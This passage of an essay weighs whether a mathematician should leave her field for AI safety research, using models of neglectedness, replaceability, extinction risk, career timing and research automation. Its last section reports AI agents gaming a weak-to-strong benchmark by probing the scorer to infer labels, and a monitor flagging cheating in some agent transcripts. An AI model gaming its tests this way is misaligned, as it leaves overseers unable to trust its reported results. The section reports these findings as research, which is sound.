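Suppose AI carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction, 1,000 people work on the problem, and doubling their number would remove 1 percent of the risk. Solving 1 percent of the problem lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Adding 1 percent more staff solves 0.01 percent of the problem, and one more person adds 0.1 percent to the staff. That person therefore lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million. If the danger is ten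 years away and the recruit works on it throughout, each year of work lowers the chance by one in ten million. The 0.01 in this calculation is the problem's tractability, which for small changes is the same as Jones's elasticity of risk, so this method depends on the same unmeasured number as his model.

80,000 Hours converts each ratio to a score on which two points mean a factor of ten. It treats two problems as a close call if their scores differ by three points or less, which is a factor of about 30. Personal fit can add up to four points, or a factor of 100. A gifted number theorist who would make a mediocre safety researcher could therefore do more good by staying in mathematics, even if AI risk scored well above it.

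*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability* observes that very few people try to solve the equation, because they usually can't put exact numbers on tractability or neglectedness. Without numbers, it is easy to double count. An advocate can credit a problem for being neglected and again for having easy gains left, although the easy gains are the reason neglect matters. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. The objection has some force, because once we know what the next recruit would achieve, we learn nothing more from the size of the field. A field may also be small because there is little useful work to do in it. 80,000 Hours accepts this, and says neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for neglecting the problem, such as not caring about those who would benefit.

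80,000 Hours' ranking of problems relies heavily on judgement. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* ranks the loss of control of AI and the use of AI to concentrate power nearly equally, but estimates that about 1,000 people work on the first and only tens on the second. If 50 people work on concentration of power, one more person expands that field by 2%, compared with 0.1% for loss of control. The two problems can then rank nearly equally only if concentration of power scores about 20 times lower on importance and tractability combined, and 80,000 Hours publishes no figures to show this.

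### Equal good from every doubling

Analysts usually assume that each doubling of effort does the same amount of good, which they call logarithmic returns. The reasoning is that people take the best opportunities first. Going from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 then achieves as much as going from 500 to 1,000, but with twice as many newcomers, so each newcomer achieves half as much. If *N* people already work in the field:

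**Value of one more person = 1.44 × value of a doubling ÷ *N***

The 1.44 (one divided by the natural logarithm of 2) is there because the first people in a doubling add more than the last.

By this rule, if nothing else changes, growth from 400 people to 1,100 reduces the value of adding one more person by 64 percent (1 − 400 ÷ 1,100). Growth to 3,000 would reduce it by 87 percent. Other things have probably changed, though. If the danger now looks 2.75 times as large as it did when the field had 400 people, the two changes cancel.

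80,000 Hours thinks theory and evidence from other fields favour logarithmic returns, but nobody has measured returns in AI safety. *Does EA have a model for scientific impact?* contains a guess that doubling a field of 1,000 people would multiply its achievements by between one and two. Logarithmic returns are near the bottom of that range. Under them, each doubling adds the same amount, and growing from one person to about 1,000 takes ten doublings, so the eleventh adds only a tenth to the total.

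In a young field, returns may rise for a while because the first few people write the textbooks and build the tools that make later recruits productive, and because some projects need a team of a certain size before they produce anything. 80,000 Hours thinks rising returns are more common within an organisation than across a whole problem. The formula also treats every recruit alike. Because supervisors are scarce in 2026, doubling the number of people who can lead juniors might achieve far more than doubling the number of juniors.

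A fixed deadline also changes the calculation, because the total research finished by then is what matters. Suppose the field has 3,000 researchers and has done 5,000 researcher-years of work so far. The total will reach 11,000 researcher-years if the deadline is two years away and 35,000 if it is ten years away, so an extra researcher-year is about three times as large a share of the total in the first case. But a three-year project is worth nothing if the deadline is in two years, so a close deadline makes some recruits' work more valuable and reduces the value of others' work to zero.

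### Who counts as working on the problem

The value of *N* depends on which researchers are counted. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, written in 2020 by a PhD student who had chosen to work on AI safety partly because of low headcounts, argues that those counts leave out most of the relevant work. The student estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academics were working on AI. Some of them study how to make current systems reliable or easier to understand, and part of that research should also help with far more capable systems. The student treated such work as 80 percent less effective than dedicated safety research and still estimated that it contributed roughly as much as the dedicated field.

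For example, suppose 3 percent of the work of 90,000 academics is relevant. That is the equivalent of 2,700 people, who count as 540 after the discount. If the dedicated field also has 540 people, the effective field is twice as large as it looked, and one more person adds half as much value.

Buck, the critic of interpretability research quoted earlier, replied that the discount should be much bigger, because the core problems need people deliberately trying to solve them. He guessed that the dedicated field did about 70 percent of the useful work. Even by his estimate, counting academics lowers the value of a recruit by 30 percent. Another commenter objected that nearly every problem has academics working on related topics, and that nobody thinks the large number of zoologists makes animal welfare a crowded cause.

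80,000 Hours usually counts only the people working directly on a problem and accounts for everyone else's effort in its tractability estimate. If the analyst is consistent, this gives the same answer as counting all effort. When half the useful effort comes from outside, doubling the dedicated staff raises total effort by only 50 percent, so it should solve less of the problem than doubling all effort would. In this example, an analyst who counts only dedicated staff but uses a tractability figure for a doubling of all effort would make a recruit look twice as valuable as she is.

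The student also expected academics and companies to do more of this work as AI improved, since unreliable systems are bad for business. A recruit planning a long career should therefore consider how neglected the problem will be later as well as now.

### What the published estimates assume

80,000 Hours estimates that working on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as effective as working on global health. AI risk receives under 1 percent as much investment, so an extra person would achieve about 100 times as much if the two problems were equally important and returns were logarithmic. A 10 percent chance of extinction is as bad as about 800 million deaths, even without counting future people, which raises the estimate. AI risk is also harder to reduce, which lowers it. 80,000 Hours describes the final figure of 100 as an attempt to balance these considerations, so it is a judgement rather than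 the result of a multiplication.

In the other estimate, 10,000 people could together lower the risk "by 1%". That would be as good as saving 80 million lives, or 8,000 each, perhaps 20 times as many as someone could save by donating to global health over a career. But 80 million is 1 percent of everyone alive, so the calculation is correct only if the 10,000 people lower the chance of extinction by a full percentage point, say from 10 percent to 9. If they instead remove 1 percent of a 10 percent risk, the chance falls to 9.9 percent and each of them saves 800 lives, only about twice as many as the donor.

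*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, shows more of its working. The student assumed a 0.75 percent chance of catastrophe and that each doubling of total research effort would cut that risk by 5 percent. A graduate would have 3.6 working years before human-level AI arrived, which would count as only 1.7 full researcher-years, in a field total of 15,000, because beginners produce less. The student also assumed that 30 percent of the graduate's work would not have happened otherwise, and that 90 billion present and future people were at stake. On these assumptions, the graduate's work would be worth as much as giving $13.6 million to GiveWell's recommended charities, which save a life for about $4,000. Allowing for the chance that AI makes such donations less useful, matching the work's value would take donations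 of about $5.1 million a year.

A forecaster then pointed out that the student had attributed the 0.75 percent to a group whose actual estimate was 25 percent. The student had used an AI model to find sources, could not say where the number came from, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions. The arithmetic is also hard to reproduce. With the stated inputs, the logarithmic formula gives about 1,700 lives, half of the 3,400 that $13.6 million would save. The 30 percent is at the top of the range given earlier for a typical fellowship graduate's *a*, so it is not especially cautious. The post mentions one earlier attempt, by Jordan Taylor in 2022, which gives higher values because it counts many more future people.

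*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a low estimate and a middle one. The table converts all of these to lives saved per year of one person's work, spreading the 80,000 Hours figures over a 40-year career.

| Main assumption | People counted | Lives per year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people lower the risk by one percentage point | Alive today | 200 |
| 10,000 people remove 1 percent of a 10 percent risk | Alive today | 20 |
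| Student's estimate: a 0.75 percent risk falls by 5 percent per doubling | 90 billion, mostly unborn | 940 |
| The student's estimate without future people | Alive today | 84 |
| Low estimate: 10,000 people have a 1 percent chance of lowering the risk by one point in 20 years | Alive today | 1 |
| Middle estimate: 2,500 people have a 50 percent chance of lowering it by five points in 5 years | Mostly alive today | 25,000 |

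The same author made the low and middle estimates on the same afternoon, yet they differ by a factor of 25,000. Most of that gap comes from different guesses about how much the whole field will achieve. Several rows also divide the field's total effect by its headcount, which gives the average effect per person. If returns are logarithmic, people who join while the field is small contribute more than that average, and later arrivals contribute less.

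#### Models that report a range

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, built a tool that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of existential catastrophe. The user enters a range for each input instead of a single number. The tool then repeatedly draws random values from those ranges and shows the spread of results, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Much of the expected value comes from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs, even for fairly simple short-term projects.

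Suppose an analysis multiplies three inputs, each equally likely to be a tenth of its best guess, equal to it, or ten times as large. The average result is then about 51 times the result from the best guesses. Nearly three quarters of that average comes from the case where all three best guesses are ten times too low, which has a 1 in 27 chance of happening. An analyst who multiplies only the best guesses misses this case, but readers who see only the average can't tell how unlikely it is.

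The tool also accounts for the chance that a project does harm. According to a commenter on the student's post, its defaults give a small AI safety project a 96.4 percent chance of no effect and a 70 percent chance that any effect is good. This implies a 2.5 percent chance of helping and a 1.1 percent chance of making things worse. If the harm and the benefit were equally large, the expected gain would be 1.4 percent of the benefit of a successful project. Someone who minds causing harm more than failing to help might reject such a project, and would want to know which kinds of safety research are most likely to do harm.

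The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and runs training, took a narrower approach in its 2023 models of programmes for students and professionals. The models estimate how many quality-adjusted research years participants will produce with and without the programme, then divide the difference by the programme's cost. A quality-adjusted research year is a year of research weighted by the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic. This approach helps a donor choose between programmes, but it does not estimate *S*. It also relies on a guess about what participants would otherwise have done, which the training programmes have not measured.

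### What employers would accept for losing a hire

Employers know more than outsiders about what a recruit contributes, so 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of effective-altruist organisations in 2017 and 2018. It asked how much in donations would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. The answers commonly ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars for a junior hire to millions for a senior one.

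These sums make sense where extra funding adds few researchers, even though they look too high next to salaries. Suppose a post costs $300,000 a year and, as in the earlier range for senior evaluators, funding one more post adds at most 0.2 of a researcher. Each added researcher then costs at least $1.5 million a year. An employer who asks for $3 million over three years is asking for less than that, at $1 million a year.

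The figures are still a poor guide to *S*. They describe people who have already proved themselves, whereas a new applicant might not work out. They also include the cost of searching for a replacement, which an employer doesn't incur by turning down an applicant. A leader whose organisation has plenty of cash will name a large sum because an extra dollar is worth little to it, so the answer may reflect the organisation's funding more than the hire's ability. And employers have no reason to subtract *F*, because that loss falls on the recruit's old field.

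### How much future generations add

Longtermism is the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours illustrates the stakes with a deliberately simple calculation in which 100 million years, at one generation per century, would contain a million generations. If all of them depend on humanity surviving the arrival of advanced AI, a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs almost anything else a researcher could do.

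The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), objects that humanity would also have to survive all the later dangers. Suppose every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and every century that people survive has the value *v*. If they survive this one, they can expect 1 ÷ *r* centuries, counting this one, so survival is worth *v* ÷ *r*. A programme that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. Therefore:

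**Value of the programme = (*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v***

Removing 1 percent of this century's risk is worth 1 percent of one century, whether *r* is 20 percent or 1 percent. At 20 percent there is more risk to remove, but humanity can expect to last only five centuries. So someone who thinks the risk is high and will stay high should expect less value from preventing a catastrophe.

Future people still matter in this model, but far less than they would if we assumed a million future generations. A century with 8 billion people contains 800 billion years of life, and the people alive today have about 320 billion years left. Counting future people multiplies the value of survival by about 12 if *r* is 20 percent, and by 250 if *r* is 1 percent.

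In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that many estimates rest on an unstated assumption that humanity will stay safe for a very long time. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about two in ten billion. He also criticises estimates that assume the future population will be the largest the planet or the galaxy could support, since people may choose to have fewer children.

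The main reply is that the present may be unusually dangerous, an idea known as the time of perils. AI risk could be mostly confined to a transition period. If people get through it and the risk then falls to 0.1 percent a century, their expected future is about 1,000 centuries. Thorstad doubts that risk would fall so far and stay there, and nobody has strong evidence either way. But even a 10 percent chance that it does, against a 90 percent chance that the risk stays at 20 percent, gives an expected future of about 105 centuries, almost all of it from the less likely case. Rethink Priorities has tested whether maximising expected value favours work on extinction by examining how the answer depends on how long the benefit lasts and whether risk falls later.

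In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) also challenge the priority given to preventing extinction, using standard population models. If a population grows at a fixed rate, saving 1 percent of the people alive today makes every later generation about 1 percent larger, because those people have descendants. This produces the same long-run gain as lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The conclusion is weaker if land or resources limit the population, because the population would then return to the same level whether or not those people had been saved.

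#### Counting only people alive now

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley avoid most of this dispute by arguing that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only their own living citizens. They use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that agencies already apply to road safety. They suggest that the United States could lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion, through a package that covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

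By the formula used earlier for *S*, a fall of that size in extinction risk would save 340,000 of 340 million Americans on average. The cost would be about $1.2 million per life saved, well below the $10 million value that agencies use. The benefit would be smaller for a catastrophe that left many survivors, but the cost per life could rise about eightfold before it reached $10 million.

Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving out future people. If a million generations were at stake, longtermism could require the living to accept extreme sacrifices, and a democratic government cannot ask voters for that. Thorstad's calculations don't affect their case, since it gives the distant future no weight. But their case depends on the 0.1 percentage point figure, which is a judgement, just as Jones's result depends on a guess about what spending would achieve.

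The mathematician therefore doesn't have to decide how much the future is worth before acting. The earlier estimates of *S* counted only living people and still ranged from about $1.8 million to $110 million a year worldwide at a 1 percent risk. Counting future generations could raise them, but it would also make anything else that affects survival more important, including some of the science she might leave.

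### Tiny probabilities

One recruit might lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million a year. Some critics think nobody should stake a career on so small a chance. They compare doing so to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. If the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value even if there is only a minute chance that he is honest, yet handing it over seems absurd.

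The comparison counts against some estimates but not others. A 5 percent chance of catastrophe is not tiny, and neither is the chance that 1,000 people make some difference to it. One person's share is small, like the effect of one vote or one vaccination. In the first example, each of the next 1,000 recruits would lower the risk by roughly one in a million. If everyone ignored effects below one in 100,000, none of these recruits would join, although together they would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save an expected eight million lives, even counting only people alive today.

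The objection is stronger against estimates that depend on an improbable future. If almost all the value comes from a small chance that civilisation lasts for millions of years, a minor error in that chance changes the answer completely. The objection also applies to projects that would work only if several unlikely things happened together, as in the extreme cases that dominate a simulation's results. A researcher can check for this by recalculating without the best 5 percent of outcomes. If the case for moving disappears, it depends on those outcomes, and she should have a reason to believe in them.

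### Critics who think the risk is small or the priorities wrong

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* collects several estimates of the risk itself, which vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Clancy also used, superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and experts at 3 percent. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent. Using 0.38 percent instead of 5 percent reduces *S* by a factor of 13.

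A risk as low as 0.38 percent does not by itself defeat the case for moving into safety research. With 3,000 researchers and an elasticity of 0.01, a year of safety research is still worth about $42 million worldwide, compared with about $10 million for a year of science. With an elasticity of 0.001, it is worth about $4 million, and the scientist should stay in science. People who doubt the risk often doubt the value of the research too. Someone who expects AI to be easy to control will probably also think that little of the current research is needed.

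Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that future systems will be tools under human control rather than agents that pursue their own goals. 80,000 Hours replies that human involvement may eventually make the results worse, which would give companies a strong incentive to remove people from the process. It adds that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two prominent critics of the standard arguments, still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1 percent. Companies do now sell agents that carry out long tasks unaided, but this shows only that people will delegate work to AI, not that they will lose control of it.

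Other critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, argue that the focus on extinction draws attention and talent away from harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and mass surveillance. In this opportunity-cost argument, *F* is the value of a researcher who would have worked on those harms. In principle, we can use the three ratios to make the comparison. Present harms are certain, and a researcher can see whether she has reduced them, so tractability may be much higher.

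The harder disagreement is over importance. A rubric based on lives and incomes will always rank a small chance of extinction above an unfair loan decision, but many people think injustice to a particular group matters in a way these totals don't measure. 80,000 Hours tells readers with different values to define importance differently, which is fair advice but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Some research helps with both extinction risk and injustice. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* lists parts of algorithmic fairness as relevant academic work, along with methods for seeing what a system has learned.

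### What the comparisons leave out for talent

Most cause comparisons measure resources in dollars, or treat dollars and people as interchangeable. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by whichever resource makes the problem look more crowded, so it would score a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 staff by the money. This may be reasonable for a donor, but a researcher needs to know how scarce people like her are. In the earlier example of a field with fixed grant budgets, 10 percent more money added only about 3 percent more researchers, because the rest went into pay. An estimate of what a 10 percent larger budget achieves is therefore a poor guide to what 10 percent more researchers would achieve.

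These analyses usually compare AI risk work with donating to global health or working on another charitable cause. They rarely consider ordinary science, though many of the strongest recruits would otherwise do it. Clancy's estimates make that comparison possible. A year of marginal science is worth about $10 million worldwide, and a life with 40 healthy years ahead is worth $4 million on the same scale, so a scientist's year is equivalent to about 2.5 lives. Every row of the table above is higher than that except the low estimate, which is one life.

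Leaving science out therefore doesn't make AI safety look better than it should. At $4,000 a life, a $10,000 donation also saves 2.5 lives, so global health is a stronger alternative than science. Donating is a strong alternative to safety research for someone who could give away millions, but not for a mathematician on a university salary, unless she would leave for finance and donate most of what she earned.

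An average can still mislead her about particular scientists. 80,000 Hours cites the medical researcher David Nalin as an example of what one career can do. He helped develop oral rehydration therapy, and work of this kind has cut deaths from diarrhoea by about 3 million a year over five decades. Bringing forward a gain of that size by one month would save 250,000 lives. Very few scientists have such an opportunity, but one who does should not give it up just because an average scientist's year is worth 2.5 lives.

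The broad category of "science" also hides large differences between fields. It covers the work of some 10 million people, while AI risk is a narrow problem, and 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look better simply because they are narrow. It would be fairer to compare the most promising branch of safety research with the most promising branch of, say, vaccine research. Such comparisons may become rarer, because 80,000 Hours said when it announced its shift towards AI that it would do little or no further research into careers outside that area.

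## Working through a full comparison, with career timing and automation

Each input to the mathematician's choice now has at least a rough range, so she can work out whether to leave number theory to test dangerous AI systems. The table gives one set of figures for a year of her time.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers that safety research gains, *a* | 0.6 | Assumed, within the 0.5 to 0.8 judged likely for someone who can already work alone |
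| Researchers that mathematics loses, *b* | 0.9 | Assumed: the university draws in a newcomer one time in ten |
| A year of her mathematics, *F* | $3 million | Assumed, above the $240,000 to $2.3 million estimated for an average researcher, to make the test a hard one |
| A year of work elsewhere, *E* | $500,000 | Assumed, for able people with well-paid alternatives |
| US residents | 340 million | Sourced: population statistics |
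| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | Sourced: roughly what US agencies use |

### What a year of safety research must be worth

Her move costs mathematics 0.9 × $3 million, or $2.7 million a year. The rest of the economy gains 0.3 of a worker, worth $150,000, so the net cost is $2.55 million. Safety research gains 0.6 of a researcher, so the move breaks even when a full year of safety research is worth $2.55 million ÷ 0.6, or $4.25 million. The guess about ordinary work has little effect on this threshold, since using the earlier $100,000 for *E* raises it only to $4.45 million.

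At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so lowering the chance of extinction by about 1.25 in a billion is worth $4.25 million. The move is worthwhile if a year of safety research lowers the chance by at least that much. Counting the whole world lowers the threshold. With *F* at $10 million and Clancy's $4 million per life for 8 billion people, a safety researcher's year must be worth $14.75 million, which requires lowering the chance of extinction by about 0.46 in a billion.

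This threshold is low enough to answer the objection that one person's effect is too small to justify giving up good science. If 3,000 researchers each lowered the risk by 1.25 in a billion every year for ten years, the total reduction would be less than 0.004 percentage points. But the threshold is low only because so many lives are at stake, and it would be the same for work on asteroids or for an AI project that achieved nothing. No experiment could detect a change of one in a billion, so she can't check whether she has met the threshold. She also can't rule out raising the risk by the same amount, which would do $4.25 million of harm a year.

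Whether she clears it depends on the size of the risk and on Jones's elasticity of risk. The next table gives the net value to Americans, per year, of her move, assuming 3,000 researchers work for ten years. The lowest risk in the table is the superforecasters' estimate.

| Chance that AI causes extinction | Elasticity of 0.001 | Elasticity of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | −$2.3 million | About zero |
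| 1% | −$1.9 million | +$4.3 million |
| 10% | +$4.3 million | +$65 million |

Someone who gave all six cases equal weight would expect a gain of about $12 million a year. Nearly all of that comes from the case in the bottom right-hand cell, and the other five average less than $1 million. She should therefore consider how plausible she finds that case before relying on the average.

### Changing the inputs

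The threshold rises quickly if safety organisations could easily have hired someone else.

| Change | Value a safety researcher's year must have | Cut in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.25 million | 1.25 in a billion |
| *a* is 0.2, as for many fellowship graduates | $11.75 million | 3.5 in a billion |
| *a* is 0.05 | $45.5 million | 13 in a billion |
| *b* is 0.3, because the university usually replaces her | $1.75 million | 0.5 in a billion |

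If *a* is zero, no value of *S* is high enough, because her arrival adds no safety research.

The work might also do harm, for instance by helping capability researchers or by giving a company false confidence in a dangerous model. If half of such jobs lower the risk, a fifth raise it by the same amount and the rest do nothing, the average job achieves 0.3 of what a helpful one does, so a helpful year has to cut the risk by 4.2 in a billion. For a small project, Rethink Priorities' tool defaults to a 2.5 percent chance of helping and a 1.1 percent chance of harm. With those figures, a helpful year would have to cut the risk by nearly 90 in a billion. If harm is as likely as help and just as large, the average is zero however large the effects are, so no threshold exists. Her choice of project could therefore affect the result more than any other input.

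Recruiting from capability research changes *F* far more than it changes *a* or *b*. The table below keeps *a* at 0.6 and sets *b* at 0.5, assuming that other people do half of the recruit's old work. It uses the earlier illustrative values for a year of a capability researcher's work, which count effects on the whole world.

| Extra risk from a year's acceleration | *F* | Value a safety researcher's year must have | Cut in the chance of extinction |
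|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$760 million | $633 million | 20 in a billion |
| 0.1 percentage points | +$120 million | $100 million | 3 in a billion |
| 0.5 percentage points | −$2.4 billion | Below zero | None needed |

In the bottom row, a funder gains by hiring the researcher even if the safety work achieves nothing. The researcher is still choosing between the safety work and an ordinary job, here worth $500,000.

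There is some evidence that *b* is low here. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company restricted work on its Astra models in August for security reasons. The share of chips going to those models fell by 59 percent in a week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. People are less interchangeable than chips, and this was a shift inside one company. If researchers were replaced to the same degree, *b* would be 0.15 and the middle row's threshold would fall to about $30 million.

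### What she is best at

The calculation has treated her as an average researcher in both fields. To allow for personal fit, let *m* be her output in safety research and *n* her output in mathematics, each as a multiple of the average researcher's. The people she displaces and the people who replace her are still average, so:

**Net value = (*m* − (1 − *a*)) × *S* − (*n* − (1 − *b*)) × *F* + (*b* − *a*) × *E***

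When *m* and *n* are both 1, this is the original equation.

| Her output compared with the average | Value an average safety researcher's year must have |
|---|---|
| Average in both fields | $4.25 million |
| Twice the average in both | $3.5 million |
| Twice the average in mathematics, average in safety | $9.25 million |
| Average in mathematics, half the average in safety | $25.5 million |

Poor fit raises the threshold so sharply because she still displaces 0.4 of an average safety researcher. If she produces half as much as the average, the field gains only 0.1 of an average researcher. An employer who could identify a better candidate would hire that person instead, but the evidence on selection suggests that employers often can't.

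She could also be better than every other candidate for the safety job and still do more good by staying. Suppose she and a former student are the only candidates for two posts, one in each field. The table gives the value of a year's work by each of them.

| | Mathematics | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematician | $6 million | $8 million |
| Her former student | $1 million | $5 million |

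She and her student would both do more valuable work in safety research, and she is better than he is in both fields. Together, their work is worth $9 million if she takes the safety post and he takes the university one, and $11 million if they swap. Moving to safety adds $2 million to the value of her work but $4 million to his, so he has a comparative advantage in safety research.

This argument holds only if the safety post is scarce and the student is a real candidate for it. An organisation that would hire them both should do so, since two safety researchers produce $13 million between them even if the university post stays empty. If the student has no interest in AI and would take only the university job, she should move. Before turning down the safety job on these grounds, she should find out who would get it.

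### When to move

On these figures, a year of retraining costs $2.75 million, because mathematics loses 0.9 of a researcher, the replacement the university sometimes hires leaves another job, and safety research has not yet gained anything. The sooner powerful AI arrives, the fewer years she has to make up that cost.

| Powerful AI arrives in | Years of safety work after retraining | Value each of those years must have |
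|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | $8.8 million |
| 4 years | 3 | $5.8 million |
| 10 years | 9 | $4.8 million |

However, on the earlier figures, a year of safety research makes up about three times as large a share of the field's total by the deadline if that deadline is two years away rather than ten, while the threshold is not quite twice as high. The nearer deadline therefore strengthens the case for moving if she can retrain in a year, but if she needs two, there is no case for moving because she would have no time left to do the research.

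The same reasoning applies to building skills. Suppose she can start now and produce one unit of safety research a year, or spend two years studying under a good supervisor and then produce two units a year. Studying is better if AI arrives more than four years from now. She doesn't know the date, so she has to work out the result for each possible date and average the results, because averaging the dates can mislead her. If she thinks one year and six years are equally likely, the average is three and a half years, which would favour starting now. But starting now produces one unit or six, an average of 3.5, while studying produces none or eight, an average of four. However, each unit counts for nearly three times as much in the one-year case, because the field will have done much less work by then. Allowing for that, starting now comes out slightly ahead.

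Forecasts allow for both cases. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, was growing about tenfold a year. According to the post, this suggests a median of three years until AI matches people at most intellectual work, though the post also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. A three-year median still implies an even chance that it takes longer, and skills that take two years to build are useful mainly if it does. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. This is a company's target, though OpenAI says it met its earlier goal of an automated research intern by September 2026.

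Some forecasters expect most alignment research to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AI systems are good enough to do it. If they are right, someone who begins retraining when that period starts will miss much or all of it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes this and argues that useful automated alignment research depends mainly on institutional capacity, which people have to build beforehand. Both views favour arriving early. If the forecasters are right, the researcher should use the time before the critical period to learn to direct AI systems that do research. If the paper is right, she might do more good by helping a safety organisation prepare to use those systems.

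If she is unsure about her fit, a year's leave from the university may be better than resigning. Suppose a year of average safety research is worth $10 million, and she is equally likely to be twice or half as productive as the average. Moving would gain about $13.5 million a year if she is twice as productive, and lose about $1.6 million a year if she is half as productive. If a trial year showed her that she was less productive, returning to mathematics would avoid about $14 million in losses over the next nine years. Since there is a 50% chance of this, the option to return is worth about $7 million on average before she starts. However, the university may not hold her post, and one year is a short time in which to judge a researcher.

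### Automation in both fields

All these figures assume that people do the research, but AI increasingly does part of it. By Anthropic's estimate, its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" here means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) summarises the method, which the company set out in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories, and Claude then researched and rated how automated each one was.

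A company's model rating its own contribution is weak evidence, but outside researchers found a large effect too. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR judged Anthropic to be improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

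Faster capability research leaves safety researchers less time. If AI doubles the speed of capability research, powerful AI that was ten years away is now five years away. A safety field that also works twice as fast will have done the same amount of work by then, but a researcher whose work AI doesn't speed up will have done half as much. Nobody knows whether safety and capability research are speeding up equally, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes metrics partly to find out. Anthropic's figures offer a hint. In one week in July, safety research received about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, but about 12 percent of the portion used for research done by AI. The company calls these low estimates because they leave out work that helps both safety and capability.

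#### Mathematics and science

The mathematician's old field is changing quickly too. The hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, are research-level and would each take a person about a week. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) reports that the best model solved 37.5 percent of them in March 2026, up from about 10 percent a few months earlier.

Such progress could move *F* in either direction. If she mainly finds proofs for problems that other people have posed, AI may soon do the same work cheaply, and she will make less difference even though the theorems are just as useful. If she is good at choosing problems and directing AI agents, she may get far more done. Halving *F* lowers her break-even value from $4.25 million to $2 million, and doubling it raises the value to $8.75 million.

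Elsewhere in science, the shortage may be moving to the people who test ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck. An experimental biologist who leaves for safety research may therefore be a bigger loss to her old field than she would have been a few years ago. Pure mathematics has less of this problem, since a computer can check a formal proof.

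#### Safety research

AI agents can already do some safety research better than people, at least where a score measures success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

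The agents had unlimited attempts at the test and many more hours than the two researchers. They also cheated in ways nobody had predicted. One trick was to change a single answer and infer the correct label from whether the score rose. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a full-scale Anthropic model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They conclude that the bottleneck is shifting from proposing and running experiments to designing tests that agents can't game.

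In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 percent. But Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results. Anthropic declines to treat this as a direct comparison. It also tested the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap for this model, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4 percent of about 1,600 agent transcripts.

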